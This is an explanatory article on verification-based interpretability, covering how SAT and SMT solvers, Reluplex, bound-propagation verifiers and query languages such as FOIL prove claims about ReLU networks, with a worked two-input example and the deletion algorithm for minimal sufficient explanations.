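# Verification-Based Interpretability: Answering Questions About Neural Networks by Checking Satisfiability, Compared with Saliency and Probing

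## Neural networks, satisfiability and three kinds of question

Verification-based interpretability uses tools from mathematical logic to study neural networks. A researcher writes a question about a network as a formula, and a program called a solver works out whether any input to the network makes the formula true. If no input does, the researcher has proved a general statement about the network, which holds even for inputs nobody has tried. If some input does, the solver returns it, and anyone can run the network on it to see the behaviour. The approach comes from software and hardware verification. Its best-known alternatives, saliency maps and probes, come from machine learning and rely on measurement instead of proof.

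### Feed-forward networks

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The inputs may be the brightness of each pixel in an image, or the readings of sensors on an aircraft. In a feed-forward network, values move through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each value from the layer before by a number called a weight, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the total. The value it passes on is its activation. The units between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden units. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the finished network is an ordinary mathematical function, though its formula would be very long.

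In most of the networks that verification researchers study, the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here z is the unit's total. If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example max(0, 2x + 1), which is 0 for every x up to −0.5 and then rises in a straight line. The output of a network of such units changes slope only where some unit switches on or off. If the on/off state of every unit is fixed, the whole network reduces to weighted sums of its inputs.

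The final layer of a classifier produces one score for each class, such as "cat" and "dog", and the network's decision is usually the class with the highest score. Many networks turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax never changes which class ranks highest, so questions about the decision don't require it.

### Satisfiability, with and without arithmetic

The satisfiability problem, SAT for short, concerns formulas whose variables can only be true or false. One of Albarghouthi's examples has three variables:

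(p or q) and (not p or r)

Setting p to true, q to false and r to true makes both brackets true, so the formula is satisfiable, and those three values are a witness. A formula that no assignment makes true is unsatisfiable.

One can prove a claim with a solver by adding the claim's negation to the formula and showing that the result has no witness. For example, consider the claim that at least one of q and r must be true whenever the formula above is. Its negation makes both false. The first bracket then requires p to be true, so the second requires r to be true, which contradicts the negation. No assignment works, so the claim holds. The stronger claim that r must be true fails. Adding "not r" leaves a formula that is satisfied when p is false, q is true and r is false, and this witness is a counterexample to the claim. A query about a neural network has the same structure. It is a formula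 in which one part describes the network and another negates a claim about it.

Three variables allow eight assignments, and each further variable doubles the number. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, and no known method solves every such formula quickly. In practice, solvers do much better than this suggests. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023) dates the breakthrough to around 2000, when solvers began to record the reason for each dead end as a new constraint so that the search doesn't repeat it. They could soon handle formulas with tens of thousands of variables from hardware and software verification. In a later experiment that compared modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers with twenty-year-old solvers on modern computers, better algorithms mattered more than faster machines.

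True and false are not enough for a neural network, whose values are real numbers. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) lets inequalities stand where the true-or-false variables stood. A small example from *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2011) shows how logic and arithmetic work together:

not (a ≥ 3) and (a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5)

A SAT solver first treats "a ≥ 3" and "a ≥ 5" as unrelated variables and finds an apparent solution in which a ≥ 3 is false and a ≥ 5 is true. A separate program for arithmetic rejects this solution, since no number is both below 3 and at least 5, and returns the constraint that a ≥ 5 implies a ≥ 3. No assignment satisfies the formula with this constraint added, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

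Formulas about neural networks usually use linear arithmetic, which allows multiplying a variable by a constant but not by another variable. Albarghouthi explains that satisfiability is harder to decide with richer arithmetic. For linear inequalities over the real numbers, the problem is NP-complete, like SAT. With polynomials, the best known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case, and with functions such as cosine, no algorithm can decide every formula.

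ReLU networks stay within linear arithmetic, at the price of splitting into cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe a tiny network with one input, two hidden units and one output, whose output always equals its input. In effect it computes

max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

Testing a million values of x could confirm that the output equals x for those values, but not for all the others. The matching query combines the network's equations with the condition that the output differs from x. If x is positive, the output is x − 0 = x. If x is negative, it is 0 − (−x) = x. If x is zero, both terms are zero, so the output is too. Every case contradicts the condition, so the query is unsatisfiable and the claim holds for all real numbers. Two hidden units allow at most four on/off combinations, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a usable solver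 can check only a tiny fraction of them individually.

### Three questions and three methods

People who ask how a network works may want to know different things. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know which inputs produced this decision. A regulator may care more about what the hidden units represent, such as whether the applicant's ethnicity can be read from them although the form never mentions it. An engineer may ask which components compute the decision, so that the bank could remove the rest without changing any refusals. *VRLLM* (2026), a paper on language models as classifiers of tables, likewise separates what a feature contributes, what information a representation carries and which internal parts compute the prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) draws similar distinctions between attributional, concept-based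 and mechanistic interpretability.

A saliency map scores each input feature using the gradient of the output, which is how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. The score is a measurement at a single point, the given input. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the input from the network's hidden activations. Its accuracy on fresh examples is evidence from samples that the property is decodable, meaning that a model of that kind can predict it from the activations. A verifier is a program that takes a claim about the network and a set of inputs, called the domain, and searches for either a proof that the claim holds for every input in the domain or an input that violates it. A proof covers the whole domain, even when the domain is infinite, as when each pixel can take any value between two limits.

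Saliency and probing both leave questions unanswered even when they work as intended. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. A thermometer reading does not show that anything depends on the temperature, and a probe can likewise detect information that plays no part in the network's decisions. Saliency reveals sensitivity to a feature but not the computation behind it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe 2016 to 2019 as the years when probing flourished and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain. They add that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information.

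Verification is a way of settling claims and is not tied to any one of the three questions. Researchers have used it on claims about input features, hidden units and circuits (parts of a network proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour). It is least suited to the question of what hidden units represent. A solver can prove that a certain combination of active units forces a certain decision, but proving that those units represent "cat" would require a definition of a cat in terms of pixels, which nobody has.

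### From checking programs to explaining decisions

The idea of proving programs correct is about as old as that of neural networks. In 1948 Alan Turing proposed machines that Albarghouthi regards as a simple form of neural network, and in 1949 Turing proved that a short program computes factorials correctly. Robert Floyd and C.A.R. Hoare introduced program verification through logical assertions in the late 1960s, and SMT solvers have had specialised uses since the late 1970s. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* gives a typical example of a bug that such methods can find. A routine for searching a sorted list adds two positions to find their midpoint. If both positions are 2³⁰ and the computer stores whole numbers in 32 bits, the sum overflows and becomes negative. A solver that models machine arithmetic can return those values as a counterexample.

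General-purpose solvers had little success with neural networks. According to Katz and colleagues, dedicated tools before 2017 could handle only very small ones, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. During the search, it lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent and corrects them later, so it only occasionally has to split into an "on" case and an "off" case. They ran it on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and uses the speed and course of two aircraft to advise holding course or turning. Among other properties, they proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

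This proof shows that a network is safe in one respect, but it doesn't explain any of the network's decisions, such as why the system just advised a left turn. The specification, the exact statement that the solver checked, came from knowledge of how aircraft ought to behave, but such specifications are hard to obtain. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification, because the hard part is asking the right questions.

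Explaining a decision requires checking a different claim, though the solver may be the same. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) started from a decision a model had already made and computed which input features were enough to guarantee it. Their toy example is a model that takes two whole numbers and outputs 2 if both are zero or below, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2) it outputs 1, and there are two minimal explanations: the first number is 3, or the second number is 2. Either fact guarantees an output of 1, whatever the other number is.

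Such a claim compares the model's decision with the model's own behaviour on other inputs, so it can be checked for an image classifier without defining a cat. For the same reason, it is no evidence that the decision was right, and even a badly trained network's mistakes have provable explanations. The useful part for a person is the short statement at the end, such as "the first number is enough", rather than the solver's chain of reasoning, which may be far too long to read. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* mentions a solver's proof about Pythagorean triples that can run to more than 200 terabytes, which other programs can check but no human could read.

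Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, traces explanations of this kind to two independent proposals. One, from mid-2018, compiled classifiers into a standard logical form. He made the other with Ignatiev and Narodytska and dates it to early 2019. He sharply criticizes explanations without guarantees, but he also acknowledges the field's poor record on neural networks. For explanations that must hold over every possible input, he sees no observable improvement since those first experiments. Researchers have therefore turned to explanations that hold within some distance of the input. They have also borrowed from saliency. *Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* (2020) used gradient-based scores to pick out the important neurons in a network's first layer. This gave the solver a smaller problem, so it could handle larger networks.

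The newest work uses verifiers to check the claims of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits in image classifiers that provably stay close to the full network across a continuous region of inputs. Earlier methods compared the two on sampled inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied proofs to language models such as GPT-2. Researchers often interpret these models using a replacement network, which is a simpler substitute for the values or computations at one layer. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how much the replacement can differ from what it should reproduce when words in a sentence are replaced by synonyms. The difference grew in the later layers. They had to treat each layer separately because verifiers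 do not yet scale to the full model.

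## Turning a question about a network into a formula

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand, and it is enough to show how a query works. Its inputs, x1 and x2, are numbers between 0 and 1, and it computes:

```
h1 = ReLU(1 − 2·x1)
h2 = ReLU(x2)
y  = 0.5 − h1 + 0.1·h2
```

The class is positive exactly when the score y is above 0. Unit h1 is on when x1 is below 0.5, and it lowers the score, so a small x1 counts against a positive decision. Unit h2 raises the score slightly as x2 grows.

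### The encoding

A solver for linear arithmetic accepts the equation for y as it stands, but a ReLU is not a linear equation. The usual remedy, which Katz and colleagues also use, is to give each unit two variables: one for its total and one for the activation it passes on. With z1 and z2 for the totals, and an "or" for the on and off cases, the network becomes:

```
z1 = 1 − 2·x1
(z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1)  or  (z1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0)
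z2 = x2
(z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2)  or  (z2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0)
y = 0.5 − h1 + 0.1·h2
0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1  and  0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
```

An assignment that satisfies all these lines describes one run of the network, that is, an input and everything the network computes from it. A run only goes from input to output, but in the formula a condition on either the inputs or y restricts the other, so a solver can start from a decision and look for inputs that produce it.

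Now take the claim that every input with x1 ≥ 0.3 is positive. Its negation is that some input with x1 ≥ 0.3 has a score of 0 or below, so the query is the encoding plus this line:

x1 ≥ 0.3 and y ≤ 0

Adding the claim itself, "x1 ≥ 0.3 and y > 0", would be a mistake, because a single input that meets both conditions would satisfy the formula, whatever the network outputs for other inputs.

In practice, nobody has to write out the network's equations. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define the current version of the standard format for such queries. The network stays in its own file, the same one that runs in the finished product, and the query contains only the conditions on its inputs and outputs. VNN-LIB counts from zero, so X[0] is x1 here:

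```
(assert (>= X[0] 0.3))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

### Two queries by hand

Since x2 is never negative, h2 always equals x2, and only h1 can switch between on and off. That leaves two cases for the query "x1 ≥ 0.3 and y ≤ 0". If h1 is on, it equals 1 − 2·x1, which is at most 0.4, so y is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If h1 is off, it equals 0 and y is at least 0.5. Both cases contradict y ≤ 0, so the query is unsatisfiable and y is positive for every input with x1 ≥ 0.3.

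The query "x1 ≥ 0.2 and y ≤ 0", by contrast, is satisfiable. The case with h1 off is still impossible, but with h1 on, h1 can now reach 0.6. At x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0 the score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.1, so (0.2, 0) is a witness for the query and a counterexample to the claim that every input with x1 ≥ 0.2 has a positive score.

The network classifies every input with x1 above 0.25 as positive and every input with x1 at or below 0.2 as negative. Between those values, the decision depends on x2. At x1 = 0.22, for example, the score is −0.06 if x2 is 0 and 0.04 if x2 is 1.

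### How solvers cut down the cases

A general-purpose SMT solver treats each ReLU as an "or". As Albarghouthi explains, it may end up trying every combination of on and off units and running the simplex method on each. Katz and colleagues tried four such solvers on eight simple, satisfiable queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. Two solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. According to its logs, it was fast when it didn't have to split into cases and timed out whenever it did. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds.

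Reluplex mostly repairs wrong values instead of splitting into cases. On the query "x1 ≥ 0.2 and y ≤ 0", such a solver could start with x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0, which makes z1 = 0.6, and set h1 = 0.5 to bring y down to 0. All the linear constraints hold, but h1 should be 0.6. Changing it to 0.6 lowers y to −0.1 and violates no other constraint, so the solver finds the witness without checking the off case. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues let Reluplex split on a unit only after five repairs.

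The solver also derives bounds during the search. From x1 ≥ 0.3 it follows that z1 is at most 0.4, so h1 is at most 0.4 and y is at least 0.1, which settles the other query without a split. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often gave bounds tight enough to fix the state of all the rest. The solver also traces each contradiction back to its cause. If it reaches a contradiction after eight splits and the fifth caused it, the solver undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth without trying their alternatives. Marabou, a widely used verifier, is the successor to Reluplex.

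**Mixed-integer encodings** replace the "or" with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Over the whole domain z1 lies between −1 and 1, so four inequalities are enough for h1:

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z1, h1 ≤ a, h1 ≤ z1 + (1 − a)

If a is 1, h1 must equal z1; if a is 0, h1 must be 0. An optimizer then looks for the lowest possible y. It first lets a be any fraction between 0 and 1, which makes the problem purely linear and quick to solve. The minimum it finds this way can be too low but never too high. With x1 ≥ 0.3, the fraction a = 0.7 allows h1 = 0.7 and y = −0.2, which no real input produces, so the optimizer has to try a = 1 and a = 0 separately. These give lower limits of 0.1 and 0.5, as in the proof by hand. If the encoding had used the tighter limit z1 ≤ 0.4, which follows from x1 ≥ 0.3, the first attempt would have given 0.1.

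**Bound propagation** computes such limits for every unit, layer by layer. If x1 is between 0.3 and 1, then z1 is between −1 and 0.4, h1 is between 0 and 0.4, and y is between 0.1 and 0.6, which proves the claim in one pass through the network.

Plain intervals are often too loose, because they ignore how quantities depend on each other. Consider the claim that y never exceeds 2·x1. Over the whole domain, y is between −0.5 and 0.6 and 2·x1 is between 0 and 2, so the intervals allow y − 2·x1 to be as high as 0.6. In fact it is never above −0.4. Verifiers of the CROWN family therefore bound each unit by linear expressions instead of plain numbers. A ReLU is never below α·z, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Replacing h1 with α·(1 − 2·x1) in the equation for y gives

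y − 2·x1 ≤ 0.6 − α

With α = 0, this is no better than the intervals. Any α above 0.6 is enough to prove the claim, and α = 1 gives the exact limit. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that improves the bound.

Even with the best slopes, linear bounds are sometimes inconclusive. The tiny network from *Reluplex*, max(0, x) − max(0, −x), always outputs x, but for x between −1 and 1, bounds of this kind can show only that the output is within 0.5 of x. If a verifier splits the range at 0, each unit is either always active or always inactive in each half, and the bounds become exact. Branch and bound repeats this splitting wherever the bounds are inconclusive.

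A verifier can split the input range, as here, or fix an undecided unit as on or off. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), fixing a unit is less straightforward because it puts a condition on the inputs, such as x ≥ 0, which ordinary bound propagation cannot use. β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound as a penalty term and adjusts the penalty's weight, β, along with the slopes. The calculations suit graphics processors, so α,β-CROWN can work on tens of thousands of subproblems at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the verifier's bound propagation also supports networks other than ReLU networks, including Transformers, the architecture behind language models.

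Bounds can also help find counterexamples. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes a verifier that, whenever its bounds are inconclusive, finds the input that would correspond to the worst output within the bounds and runs the network on it. For x1 ≥ 0.2 in the example network, the lower bound on y is −0.1, at the corner (0.2, 0), and running the network there confirms the counterexample. If the input is not a counterexample, the verifier discards inputs that it has already proved safe, which leaves less to split.

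### Proved, refuted and unknown

A verifier may prove a claim, refute it, or return "unknown". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, meaning it never reports a false claim as verified but may fail to verify a true one. Adding branch and bound makes it complete, so it would reach a verdict on every claim given enough time. But verifiers run with a time limit, so complete methods can also return "unknown".

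Katz and colleagues got all three verdicts when they checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. For 41 of the 45 networks, they proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a certain threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver ran out of time on the other four. They also expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advice in similar situations, but the solver found counterexamples for 35 networks. They judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

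### Questions that fit into one query

The conditions in a VNN-LIB query contain no "for all" or "there is". The solver looks for an input that meets all of them, which is equivalent to putting a single "there is" in front of the conditions. One query can therefore determine whether a certain kind of input exists. It can also determine whether all inputs have some property, because the solver can search for an input that lacks it.

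Version 1.0 of the format allowed only one network, with one input and one output. Roy and colleagues added conditions on hidden units and queries about several networks at once, such as a network before and after retraining, or two copies of the same network. Suppose x2 in the example network is a protected feature, such as gender, that should not affect decisions. A query can give both copies the same x1, let x2 differ, and require one score to be above 0 and the other not. This query is satisfiable, for example with x1 = 0.22 and the values 0 and 1 for x2. If it were unsatisfiable, changing x2 alone could never change a decision.

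### FOIL

Someone still has to construct each of these queries, whereas database users can state new questions in a general language and let the software find the answers. *Foundations of Languages for Interpretability and Bias Detection* (Barceló, Pérez and Subercaseaux, 2020) proposed a similar language for trained models. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) developed it into FOIL, short for first-order interpretability logic.

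FOIL is for models whose features are all yes-or-no. Its variables stand for partial inputs, in which each feature is 1, 0 or undefined (⊥). It has only two basic predicates. Pos(x) means that x has no undefined features and the model classifies it as positive. The other, x ⊆ y, means that y agrees with x wherever x is defined. In an example with seven features, a bank's customer might want to know whether the model would ever lend to someone who is married and has no children:

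∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x)

Suppose that x1 and x2 in the example network could only be 0 or 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) would be positive and the other two negative. The partial input (1, ⊥) would then be a sufficient explanation of the decision on (1, 0), because the decision is the same however one fills the gap. In general, a partial input y is a sufficient explanation of the decision on x if

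Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z ((y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z)))

where Full(x) means that x has no undefined features. A slightly longer formula adds that no smaller part of y would do.

Arenas and colleagues tested an implementation with 60 random queries on 24 decision trees, which had up to 350 features and 1,000 leaves. No query took more than 2.5 seconds. But those queries were of a restricted kind, and some others are hard even for decision trees. For example, it is hard to decide whether a partial input can be completed so that the result is positive and stays positive whichever single feature is flipped. Queries about neural networks are harder still. Barceló and colleagues point out that even deciding whether a ReLU network classifies any input as positive, written ∃x Pos(x), amounts to solving SAT.

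Numeric features are another obstacle. A decision tree compares a feature such as age with a few thresholds, so all ages between two neighbouring thresholds are equivalent, and a few yes-or-no features can replace the number. That doesn't work for the example network, because for any two values of x1 between 0.2 and 0.25, some value of x2 makes the network classify them differently. If x2 is 0.7, for example, the class is negative at x1 = 0.21 and positive at x1 = 0.22. FOIL also can't express counting, which rules out popular scores like SHAP that average a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

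### The network as a function and as a graph

Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2025), in *Query Languages for Neural Networks*, compare two languages that do handle real numbers. The black-box language consists of first-order logic over the real numbers and a symbol F for the function that the network computes. For instance, the output is stable around an input a if

∀x (d(x, a) < ε → |F(x) − F(a)| < δ)

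where d is a measure of distance. The language can even define the derivative of F, and so the gradients behind saliency maps, by spelling out the textbook definition. It cannot refer to anything inside the network.

The white-box language treats the network as a graph with numbers attached to its units and connections. Variables in its formulas stand for units instead of real numbers, and the formulas can sum values, as SQL queries can. A formula can count the units in a layer or find units whose removal would change the output on a given input by less than ε. On the input (0.8, 0.5), the example network's score is 0.55. Removing h1 makes no difference because it is off, and removing h2 lowers the score by 0.05. With ε = 0.1, both units count as useless for this input, though h1 is responsible for every negative decision the network makes.

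The main result is that the white-box language can express every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic, if the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed. Grohe and colleagues paraphrase this as "SQL can verify neural networks." This is possible because the weights determine where the function bends, even though white-box formulas range over finitely many units and black-box formulas over infinitely many numbers. For example, the unit h1 has bias 1 and weight −2, so it switches at −1/(−2) = 0.5. A white-box formula can compute such points, or the corresponding boundaries when there are more inputs, and so divide the input space into regions where the network is linear. A statement about all real inputs then becomes a statement about finitely many regions. The converse is false, because only the white-box language can express whether the integral of a one-input network's output from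 0 to 1 is zero.

Without the restriction on layers, the white-box language can express only trivial properties of the function, which hold for all networks or for none. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) gives the intuition that white-box formulas can express only local properties of the graph, but one can replace a connection with a long chain of connections of weight 1 without changing the function. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) adds recursion, so that a formula can evaluate networks of any depth. Even then, some very simple questions are NP-complete, such as whether a network's output is ever nonzero. These results concern what is possible in principle, and the 2025 paper leaves open how useful white-box queries could be in practice.

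### Networks as automata

*Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues, 2022) instead represents the network as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. Here the string contains the binary digits of the network's inputs and outputs side by side. The digits go on forever, so the automaton can handle exact real numbers. It accepts a string only if the outputs are those the network computes from the inputs. Sälzer and colleagues build it from small automata that add, multiply by a constant or apply a ReLU.

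To answer a question, Sälzer and colleagues combine the network's automaton with others that express the question's conditions. To check whether an explanation is sufficient, they run two copies of the network's automaton in parallel, one on the original input and one on any input with the same values for the chosen features. The explanation is correct if the combined automaton never accepts, because acceptance would mean that the outputs differ. This check takes time proportional to the number of states, which grows exponentially with the size of the network. Sälzer and colleagues call the approach "conceptual rather than practical". It might be useful for comparing two networks, because a single finite automaton captures everything a network does.

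### When one check is not enough

In all these approaches, it is much harder to find a small explanation than to check one. The example network gives the input (0.3, 0.5) a score of 0.15. Someone who wants to explain this positive decision with at most k features is asking whether the following is true:

There is a set S of at most k features such that the network classifies every input that agrees with (0.3, 0.5) on S as positive.

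A satisfiability query can handle "there is" on its own, and "for all" through negation, but not one inside the other, which logicians call an alternation of quantifiers. Negating the whole statement doesn't help, because the result, "for every such set, there is an input that agrees on the set and is not positive", still has one inside the other.

The direct solution is to run a query for each set in turn. With k = 1 there are three sets. The empty set fails because some inputs have y ≤ 0. The set {x2} fails because "x2 = 0.5 and y ≤ 0" is satisfiable, for example by (0, 0.5) with a score of −0.45. The set {x1} succeeds because "x1 = 0.3 and y ≤ 0" is unsatisfiable. This approach becomes impractical for larger inputs, since an image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 2 × 10²² sets of ten pixels. The method of Sälzer and colleagues has the same problem, because it may need a separate check for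 every set of the chosen size.

Some questions with alternating quantifiers are easier. For example, the input (0.1, 0) is negative, and we may want the smallest d for which changing each feature by at most d can produce a positive input. The query "some input within d is positive" is unsatisfiable for d = 0.14 and satisfiable for d = 0.15, so the answer lies between them, and repeatedly halving the interval finds it to any precision needed. This works because increasing d only adds inputs, so a satisfiable query stays satisfiable. Feature sets have a similar but weaker property. If a set guarantees the decision, so does any larger set that contains it. However, a failed check on one set of ten pixels does not determine whether another set of ten that only partly overlaps it would pass.

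## Proving which input features are enough for a decision

Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision can take an enormous number of queries. Most explanation methods instead find a set that guarantees the decision but would no longer do so if any one feature were removed. This takes about one query per feature.

### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

Suppose a classifier f assigns the class c to an input v, and D is the domain. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation of this decision if

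for every x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c

A set C is a contrastive explanation if changing only features in C can change the class:

there is an x in D such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C, and f(x) ≠ c

A single query can test whether some features are sufficient for a decision and whether the remaining features are contrastive. The solver fixes the first set at their values in v, lets the others vary, and searches for an input with a different class. If the query is unsatisfiable, the fixed features are sufficient. If it is satisfiable, the free features are contrastive, and the witness shows a change to them that changes the class. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states that a set is contrastive exactly when its complement is not sufficient.

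The set of all features is always sufficient, so only smaller sets are informative. An explanation is usually required to be subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it is sufficient.

### The deletion algorithm

The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time:

1. Free the next feature, in addition to those that are already free.
2. Ask the verifier for an input with a different class.
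3. If the query is unsatisfiable, leave the feature free. If it is satisfiable, fix the feature again.

The features that are still fixed at the end form the explanation.

The example network gives the input (0.9, 0.6) a score of 0.56, so the decision is positive. Suppose the algorithm tries to free x2 first. The query is "x1 = 0.9 and y ≤ 0". With x1 at 0.9, h1 is off and y is at least 0.5, so the query is unsatisfiable and x2 stays free. Freeing x1 as well leaves only the condition y ≤ 0, which a solver can satisfy with x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.6, where y = −0.44. The algorithm therefore fixes x1 again. The explanation is {x1}, because the decision is positive for any x2 as long as x1 is 0.9.

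The algorithm needs to try freeing each feature only once. When it fixes a feature again, it has found a witness, an input that gets a different decision and differs from the original only in that feature and the ones already free. Later steps can only free more features, so the witness still shows that this feature can't be freed. Later queries tend to be harder because the solver has to search a larger space.

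### How far the other features may vary

In their experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues let free features take any value in the domain. Wu, Li and colleagues argue in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2026) that this can make explanations too coarse to be useful. As in much recent work, they let each free feature vary only within a radius ε of its original value. The definitions stay the same, but the domain D is smaller.

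The choice of radius can change the explanation. For the earlier input (0.9, 0.6), a radius of 0.6 keeps x1 at or above 0.3, and every input with x1 ≥ 0.3 is positive. No feature needs to stay fixed, so the empty set is sufficient.

With a radius of 0.66, the input can change to (0.24, 0), where the score is −0.02, so at least one feature must stay fixed. Fixing either one is enough, because the score stays at 0.5 or more with x1 fixed and at 0.04 or more with x2 fixed at 0.6. The deletion algorithm returns whichever feature it tries last. With a radius of 0.7, x1 can fall to 0.2, where the score is −0.04 even if x2 stays at 0.6, so {x1} is the only minimal explanation. Someone who saw only the explanation {x2} for a radius of 0.66 might conclude that x1 hardly matters, although it has far more influence on the score.

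### Several explanations for one decision

A decision can have several minimal explanations of different sizes. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) describes a network with three features that can each be 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), both {1, 2} and {3} are subset-minimal explanations. The deletion algorithm returns {1, 2} if it tries to remove feature 3 first, and {3}, the smallest explanation, if it tries to remove feature 3 last.

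The minimal contrastive explanations in this example are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element of each. Both {3} and {1, 2} are hitting sets for {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and no proper subset of either is. In general, the minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive ones, and vice versa. If the fixed features include none from some contrastive set, all the features in that set are free, and changing them could change the class. Fixing at least one feature from every contrastive set prevents this. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which {2, 3} is the only minimal sufficient explanation, so the minimal contrastive ones are {2} and {3}, and changing either feature alone can change the class.

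Ignatiev and colleagues use hitting sets to find smallest explanations. Their algorithm collects contrastive sets from witnesses and always tests a smallest set that hits all those found so far. In the three-feature example, the algorithm first tests the empty set. The solver might return the witness (1, 0, 0), in which features 2 and 3 have changed. The algorithm can then test {2}, which hits {2, 3}. This test gives the witness (0, 1, 0), so the next candidate must also hit {1, 3}. The smallest set that hits both is {3}. The query with feature 3 fixed is unsatisfiable, so {3} is a smallest explanation. With many features, the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

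Proving that an explanation is not much larger than the smallest one takes less computation than finding the smallest. Any feature that can change the class by itself belongs to every sufficient explanation. Bassan and Katz find these features with one query each, and the queries are fairly easy because all other features stay fixed. They then look for pairs of other features that can change the class together, since every sufficient explanation must contain at least one member of each pair. If this shows that every explanation has at least five features, and the deletion algorithm has found one with seven, then that explanation is at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest. On MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the average ratio after an hour was 1.61.

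An explanation that includes a feature does not prove that the feature matters by itself, since another explanation may leave it out. *VeriX* (Wu, 2024) suggests that explanations could expose bias in a model that diagnoses skin conditions, because the patient's skin tone would appear among the features. If a sufficient explanation leaves out skin tone, changing skin tone alone cannot change this diagnosis within the domain. But when an explanation includes it, the diagnosis might change only if other features change too. Finding out whether changing skin tone alone can change the diagnosis requires checking whether skin tone is contrastive by itself.

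### Early results on tables and images

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the deletion algorithm on twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. They encoded the networks as mixed-integer programs. Computing an explanation typically took a fraction of a second, and explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average. The smallest possible explanations contained 52.6% on the nine datasets where the search for them finished, but it ran out of time on the other three. Ignatiev and colleagues doubted that the smaller explanations were worth the extra time.

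Some of the explanations were short. One dataset records how members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues, and the task is to predict their party. For one member whom the networks classified as Republican, three to five votes were enough to guarantee the prediction, depending on which of four separately trained networks made it.

Images were much harder. For networks that only had to distinguish two digits, an explanation took 53 seconds to compute on average and contained 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500. The search for a smallest explanation never finished within an hour.

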